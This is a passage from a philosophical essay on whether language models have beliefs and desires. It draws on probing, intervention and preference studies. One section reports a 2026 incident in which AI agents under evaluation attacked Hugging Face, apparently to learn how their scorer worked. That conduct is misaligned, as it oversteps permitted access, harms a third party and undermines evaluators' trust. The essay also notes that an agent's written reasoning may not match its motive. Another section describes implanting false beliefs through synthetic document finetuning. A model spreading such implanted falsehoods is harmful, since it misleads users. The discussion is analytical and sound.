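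The new category may be too broad to be very useful. A thermostat's reading never combines with other states to yield conclusions, so it has little in common with Anna's belief or the host's sentence. Nanay's "representation" had the same weakness. Chalmers expects AI systems to obey some version of platitude (c), but he thinks it is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. If so, it can't also show that systems with these attitudes have something further in common. He acknowledges that researchers still have to define the new attitudes precisely and work out what they explain.

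Schwitzgebel has a similar device. As Chalmers notes, he offers "belief*", a modified notion of belief that sidesteps questions about consciousness. He thinks we will decide whether robots "believe" things by what is useful to say. Such a decision would be about a type, since the host's dispositions would be the same the day after we made it as the day before. In the same way, a dandelion does not change when a gardener decides to call it a weed. (For an interpretivist like Curry, the decision might do more, because people who adopted such a model of robots would help to make it true that robots have beliefs.)

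It also matters why people find the word useful. If it helps them predict what a robot will do when they say that it believes the door is locked, the success of their predictions is some evidence that the word marks a projectible kind. The word's usefulness is not evidence of this if people use it only because it is shorter than the alternatives.

Grzankowski and colleagues propose that Fodor's conditions may define a leaner state, which they call "F-belief", even if they may leave out much of what human belief involves. As a working hypothesis, they suggest that F-belief is a real mental kind and that language models sometimes have it. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right about the host, it has F-beliefs. Unlike the other two proposals, this one includes the claim that the new type is a real kind, so an eliminativist can ask the old question about it. Researchers would have to show that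 people and machines with F-beliefs are alike in ways that can't be inferred from Fodor's conditions.

### Caution about the word "belief"

Shanahan had written that a bare language model does not really know anything, and some readers took him to mean that these systems can never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he tries to avoid claims about what things really are. He wants people to be more careful with the word "belief", because it is not always appropriate to use it about what a language model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. He therefore draws neither the type conclusion nor the token conclusion.

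Shanahan considers a series of increasingly capable systems. A bare language model only returns probabilities for the next piece of text, and he finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. A chatbot does behave, and he is happy to say casually that ChatGPT "thinks" somebody wrote a certain paper. But a simple chatbot can't go and check whether a nearby pot is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" originally applies to cases where someone looks, finds something out and acts differently as a result. He sees less need for caution with systems that can see, use tools or control a body, including a virtual one.

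A functionalist can read the pot example as a point about platitude (a). The sight of a full pot would not cause any state in the chatbot, although a user's description of the pot would. The host fits the platitude better, because it can go to a door in Smallville and find out who is there. It learns this from a written description rather than through a camera, so it falls somewhere in the middle of Shanahan's series.

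Lin recommends reserving words like "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, as functionalists already do. Lin also says that language models have no unified beliefs or intentions. But once someone has specified a role, researchers have to investigate whether a given system has a state that fills it, and the answer may differ between a bare language model and the host.

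### Explaining beliefs away

Some sceptics go further and say that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word, or only multiply matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that an explanation of this kind rules out beliefs only if it competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs and is the better of the two. The two may not compete. Neuroscientists could in principle explain Anna's walk by describing her neurons, and most people would not conclude that her belief had nothing to do with it. The sceptic has to say why the two explanations are compatible in her case but not in the host's.

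The sceptic's explanation isn't clearly better either. "It predicts the next word" fits whatever a model writes, so we can't use it to work out what the model will do next. If we say the host believes someone is knocking, we can predict that it will go to the door, and that prediction could turn out false. Pettit's account of program explanation shows how both explanations could be right.

Other sceptics appeal to the history of language models. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from a language model has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people have in mind in order to predict what they write. This history matters even less on the token reading, because the platitudes describe what causes a belief now and what it leads to, not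 how the believer came to be built that way.

Grzankowski and colleagues say that if such arguments succeeded in every case, philosophers might have to give up the everyday concept of belief, since people apply it so readily to language models. That seems too strong, because people stopped attributing moods to the sea without having to stop attributing them to each other.

Sceptics also point to language models' failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she probably doesn't understand arithmetic. Likewise, a model that fails when someone rephrases a problem may not understand it. Grzankowski and colleagues urge caution, because a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters.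 People make mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

These examples show that a single failure proves little, but for a functionalist, a pattern of failures is better evidence than anything about training. Suppose the host answers the door when its file contains the sentence "Someone is knocking" but ignores the sentence "Someone is rapping on the door", or goes to the door even when it plans to avoid visitors. Its state would then lack much of the belief role.

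## Measurements of beliefs and goals in language models

Researchers with a copy of a language model can examine its internal computation as well as its behaviour. They can read every number the model computes while it processes "Someone is knocking at the door", change some of those numbers, and see whether the host still goes to the door.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note that we can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but that a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They think access to the model's internals makes up for this disadvantage, so they recommend looking for beliefs there, although they accept that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation.

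### Reading a state and changing it

A language model splits text into chunks called *tokens* and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activation*. It revises these lists in a series of steps called *layers*, each of which also passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute the probability of each possible next token.

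A *probe* is a separate and much simpler program that reads some property from the activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on many statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activation at the end of each statement in one chosen layer. They label each activation true or false, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. The probe has no access to the statements themselves. A common kind is the linear probe:

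score = σ(w · (h − m))

Here h is the activation, m is the average activation in the training set, and w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.8 and −0.5 after subtracting the average, and the weights were 3 and 1. The total would be 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 and the score 0.87, so the probe would classify the statement as true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

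An *intervention* changes an activation while the model is running. In the example, researchers might subtract half of each probe weight from the activation, leaving −0.7 and −1.0, which lowers the probe's score to 0.04. They then let the model finish and compare its output with its output for the same prompt without the change.

A probe tests a type, because it works only if the activations for many true statements share something that the activations for false ones lack. A high score for one statement shows that its activation resembles those for other true statements, much as finding a P state in Ben showed which neural kind his state belonged to. An intervention in a single run tests a token, because it shows what difference this activation made to this output. Researchers can run a model twice from exactly the same state, with and without the intervention, whereas the main result of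 the false-memory experiment depended on comparing different mice.

In practice the two methods overlap. Researchers often use a probe to find the direction for an intervention. If they then average the intervention's effects over many prompts, they are again describing a type.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

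*Accuracy* means that the representation separates true statements from false ones on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, and a probe trained on those may have learned to detect what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell's early probe, from 2023, relied on accuracy alone. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained it on other negated sentences.

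A method for measuring beliefs is *coherent* if it gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, gives paraphrases the same verdict, and also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent method must give the two claims opposite verdicts. However, this standard doesn't single out belief, because many other properties are also coherent, including being true in some imaginary world.

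*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation, as a believer would, to produce its output. In one of their examples, it is raining and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

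The use requirement comes closest to what Lewis's platitudes require. A false belief is still a belief, so it would be odd to require accuracy of a single state, but it makes sense to require it of a whole group of states. Uniformity is a requirement on the attitude kind. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects. They say it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Someone who accepted the type conclusion and rejected the token conclusion would say much the same.

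### How far a truth direction reaches

The best recent studies test probes on kinds of statement the probes were not trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights. They used nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements about cities or arithmetic. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

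Probes for simple facts about cities were nearly perfect from an early layer. The results for other combinations, in the model they describe in most detail, were mixed:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, early layers | Negated facts | about 0 |
| Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting in lists of five cities | Counting in lists of five cities | 0.82 |
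| One-step arithmetic | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

In the early layers, a probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France" tended to classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, so a failure like the one Herrmann and Levinstein found may depend partly on which layers researchers probe.

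The counting results fit less well with a single truth direction. A probe trained on five-city lists could tell true from false fairly well, so the information was in the activations, but the probe trained on two-city lists could hardly find it. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. They did not examine what the models wrote afterwards, so their study provides no evidence about whether the models use this information. They also note that the models may encode truth in ways that a linear probe would miss.

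Researchers disagree about how well truth directions transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well, while *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in wording degrade truth representations across several probing methods and model families. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that both can be right, because models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. Its evidence includes a geometrical measure of the similarity between two probes, which predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

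The same paper also tested interventions and found that the domain-specific directions controlled the models' behaviour better than the general ones. This is a problem for the view that believing is one kind of internal state with one causal role. The states that a general probe groups together do have something in common, but it seems to be less closely tied to the model's behaviour than the differences between domains are. A particular state in one of those domains could still have affected a particular answer.

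### Implanting a belief

Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones. A network would encode active attitudes in its activations, which last only for one run, and standing attitudes in its weights. Researchers can study standing beliefs by changing what a model has stored and seeing how much else changes.

Early fact-editing methods altered a few weights to replace one stored fact with another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a recent method of this kind and found that it might implant one consequence of a fact without the rest. They had much more success with a newer technique, *synthetic document finetuning*. One language model writes articles, textbook pages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers then train a second model further on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000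 ordinary web pages.

Researchers gave 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, either by retraining it or through a persuasive prompt. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the retrained and the prompted models usually used the false claim in tasks like these, but the prompted models often gave it up when challenged. The retrained models mostly kept to it when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense, or used another model to argue against the claim.

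This is much better evidence of a belief role than a probe's score, because the model combined the claim with other information and acted on it sensibly in tasks that never mentioned it. But it doesn't identify an attitude token. Retraining can change many weights, as it did in the 1990 networks, and behavioural tests don't show which internal state made the model write 450 into the oven's code. The scoring may also have made the beliefs look more definite than they were, since Slocum and colleagues left out responses too ambiguous to classify.

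The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model retrained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The bushfire commanders' predictions were inconsistent in a similar way, and Schwitzgebel could count the model as another in-between case.

### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

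Research on goals usually starts from choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required them to choose one. They then looked for a *utility*, a number for each outcome, that would account for the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated each utility as varying randomly around an average:

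P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x's mean is one unit higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

If models chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

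Part of this ranking may come from the format of the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when researchers asked about the value of lives in different countries without offering a neutral answer, a hierarchy of countries appeared, as in the original study. When they offered one, the scores were more uniform. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choose coherently between investments but often weigh identical portfolios differently when researchers change the portfolios' labels or positions. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's ranking of countries also shifts with its deployment context.

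Mazeika and colleagues knew that order could affect the answers, so they asked each question in both orders and combined the results. But combining answers creates another difficulty. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models to choose between moral violations in several sets of scenarios. Most sets gave weak or unstable rankings, but pooling a model's answers produced a consistent ranking that matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

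An invented example shows how this can happen. A model says which of two acts is worse, in three sets of scenarios:

| | Lying or stealing? | Stealing or cheating? | Lying or cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | lying | stealing | cheating |
| Set 2 | lying | cheating | lying |
| Set 3 | stealing | stealing | lying |
| Majority | lying | stealing | lying |

The majority answers rank lying as worst, then stealing, then cheating. But the answers in set 1 form a cycle, set 2 ranks cheating as worse than stealing, and set 3 ranks stealing as worst. Likewise, the three P states discussed earlier together tended to satisfy every platitude, although no single state did. Someone who attributes the majority ranking to the model is describing a type, and it would be a mistake to use that ranking to explain what the model did in set 1.

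The remaining inconsistencies may not be random either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that random variation around one ranking can't explain their structure, even when researchers keep the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A single ranking could still predict most choices, but the finding suggests that a model may have several rankings and use different ones for different questions.

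### Do the preferences lead to action?

A desire should also affect what its owner does to get the thing desired. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the choice experiment with outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality, and found that one ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. A panel of other language models compared pairs of texts without being shown the outcome named in either prompt.

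| Difference between the prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better or worse, and the judges could tell, but a preferred outcome did not reliably affect how well the models wrote. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings.

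Their conclusion is reasonable, but platitude (c) also requires a belief about how to get what one wants. Perhaps the models represented some outcomes as better but did not represent the sponsor's promise as real. The result for harmful outcomes is some evidence against this, because a promise did affect the writing in that case. But training to avoid harmful requests could have caused that effect without any reasoning about what the sponsor would do.

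Preferences may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questions with their moves in the final round of several games, when they no longer have to plan ahead. Preferences fitted to the answers did not fully predict the moves, and the most consistent difference was about the model's own monetary payoff.

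On the type reading, these results suggest that whatever produces the rankings is not the kind of state that has the desire role. They don't rule out that a model sometimes has a state with that role. Some state in the models made them write better when a prompt urged them to, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether it had the rest of the role.

### A motive inferred from transcripts

People also attribute goals to AI systems after watching what they do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that graded the agents' work) rather than by stealing answer keys.

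The investigators' main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They say that their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

If the judgement is about one particular agent, its written reasoning is evidence of its motive. But an agent could write down one reason and act on another, just as Clouseau might be wrong about which belief led him to his conclusion. Researchers could test the motive better by restarting the agent from just before it joined the attack, with an accurate description of the scorer added to its prompt. If it still joined, it probably wasn't acting out of curiosity about the scorer. They could also restart it with the answer keys in its prompt instead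 of the description.

If METR's conclusion is a judgement about the group, it needs different evidence. Roughly 700 agents took part, and their combined messages could show a clear aim that many of them lacked, just as pooled moral choices can show a ranking that no set of scenarios produced. Investigators would have to check individual agents to see how many fit the description. They would also want "wanted to understand the scorer" to be projectible, so that it predicted, for example, which agents would lose interest once they knew how the scorer worked.

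METR's judgement doesn't depend on a theory of desire. An investigator who doubts that the agents wanted anything could restate it in terms of goals in Chalmers's broad sense, and the same evidence would support the restated judgement.

### A worked case

Suppose the host in Smallville has tried its front door, and the program has stored the sentence "The front door is locked." Researchers put this sentence at the start of several prompts, read the model's activation at the full stop, and then shift that activation towards falsehood, using a truth direction from a probe trained on facts about cities. All figures in this example are invented.

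| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| New statements about cities | AUROC 0.97 |
| Statements about Smallville | AUROC 0.72 |
| "The front door is locked" | score 0.94 |
| "Nobody can open the front door without a key" | score 0.58 |

| Probability that the host … | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| fetches the key, when it wants to let a guest in | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| does so after an equally large push in a random direction | 0.90 | 0.88 |
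| stays in its chair, when it wants to keep visitors out | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| concludes that the guests are still outside | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The score of 0.94 means that the activation resembles those of true statements about cities, not that the host is 94% confident. An AUROC of 0.72 on statements about Smallville means that the probe would rank a false one above a true one 28% of the time. The paraphrase also gets a much lower score, which is a failure of coherence. From the probe alone, researchers could conclude that the activation carries some information correlated with truth, but not that the host believes the door is locked.

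The interventions support a stronger claim. The push made the host much less likely to fetch the key, and a random push of the same size did not, so the direction of the push mattered. The state also had different effects with different goals. It led the host to fetch the key when a guest was welcome and to stay in its chair when visitors were unwelcome. Later words in a prompt can't affect an earlier activation in a model of this kind, so the activation was exactly the same whichever goal followed. This is about as close as anyone could come to testing what one state would have done if its owner had wanted something else.

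The last row is less favourable. The prompt included the sentence "If the front door is locked, the guests are still outside", so according to platitude (b), the host should tend to conclude that the guests are still outside. The push hardly affected whether it did. The state may play no part in this inference. Alternatively, the model may have passed the information on to later tokens before the layer where the researchers intervened, which they could check by intervening at an earlier layer.

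Until they have checked, they can say that in these runs the host had a state that led it to act as if the door was locked, and that this state played at least part of the role of a belief. The door itself had caused the host to store the sentence, as platitude (a) requires. If an earlier intervention also blocked the inference, a functionalist who treats particular states as primary could say that the host believed the door was locked.

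If the push had changed nothing in any row, the researchers could not have concluded that the host lacked the belief. They might have chosen the wrong direction or layer, or the model might have had a second way of producing the same action.

These figures don't show that believing is a kind of state in language models. To show that, the researchers would need to test the same direction on many stored sentences. If it changed the host's actions for only 30 out of 100 sentences, they would have good reason to doubt that the direction marks a general state of belief, but the host would still have gone for the key because of what it had stored about the door.
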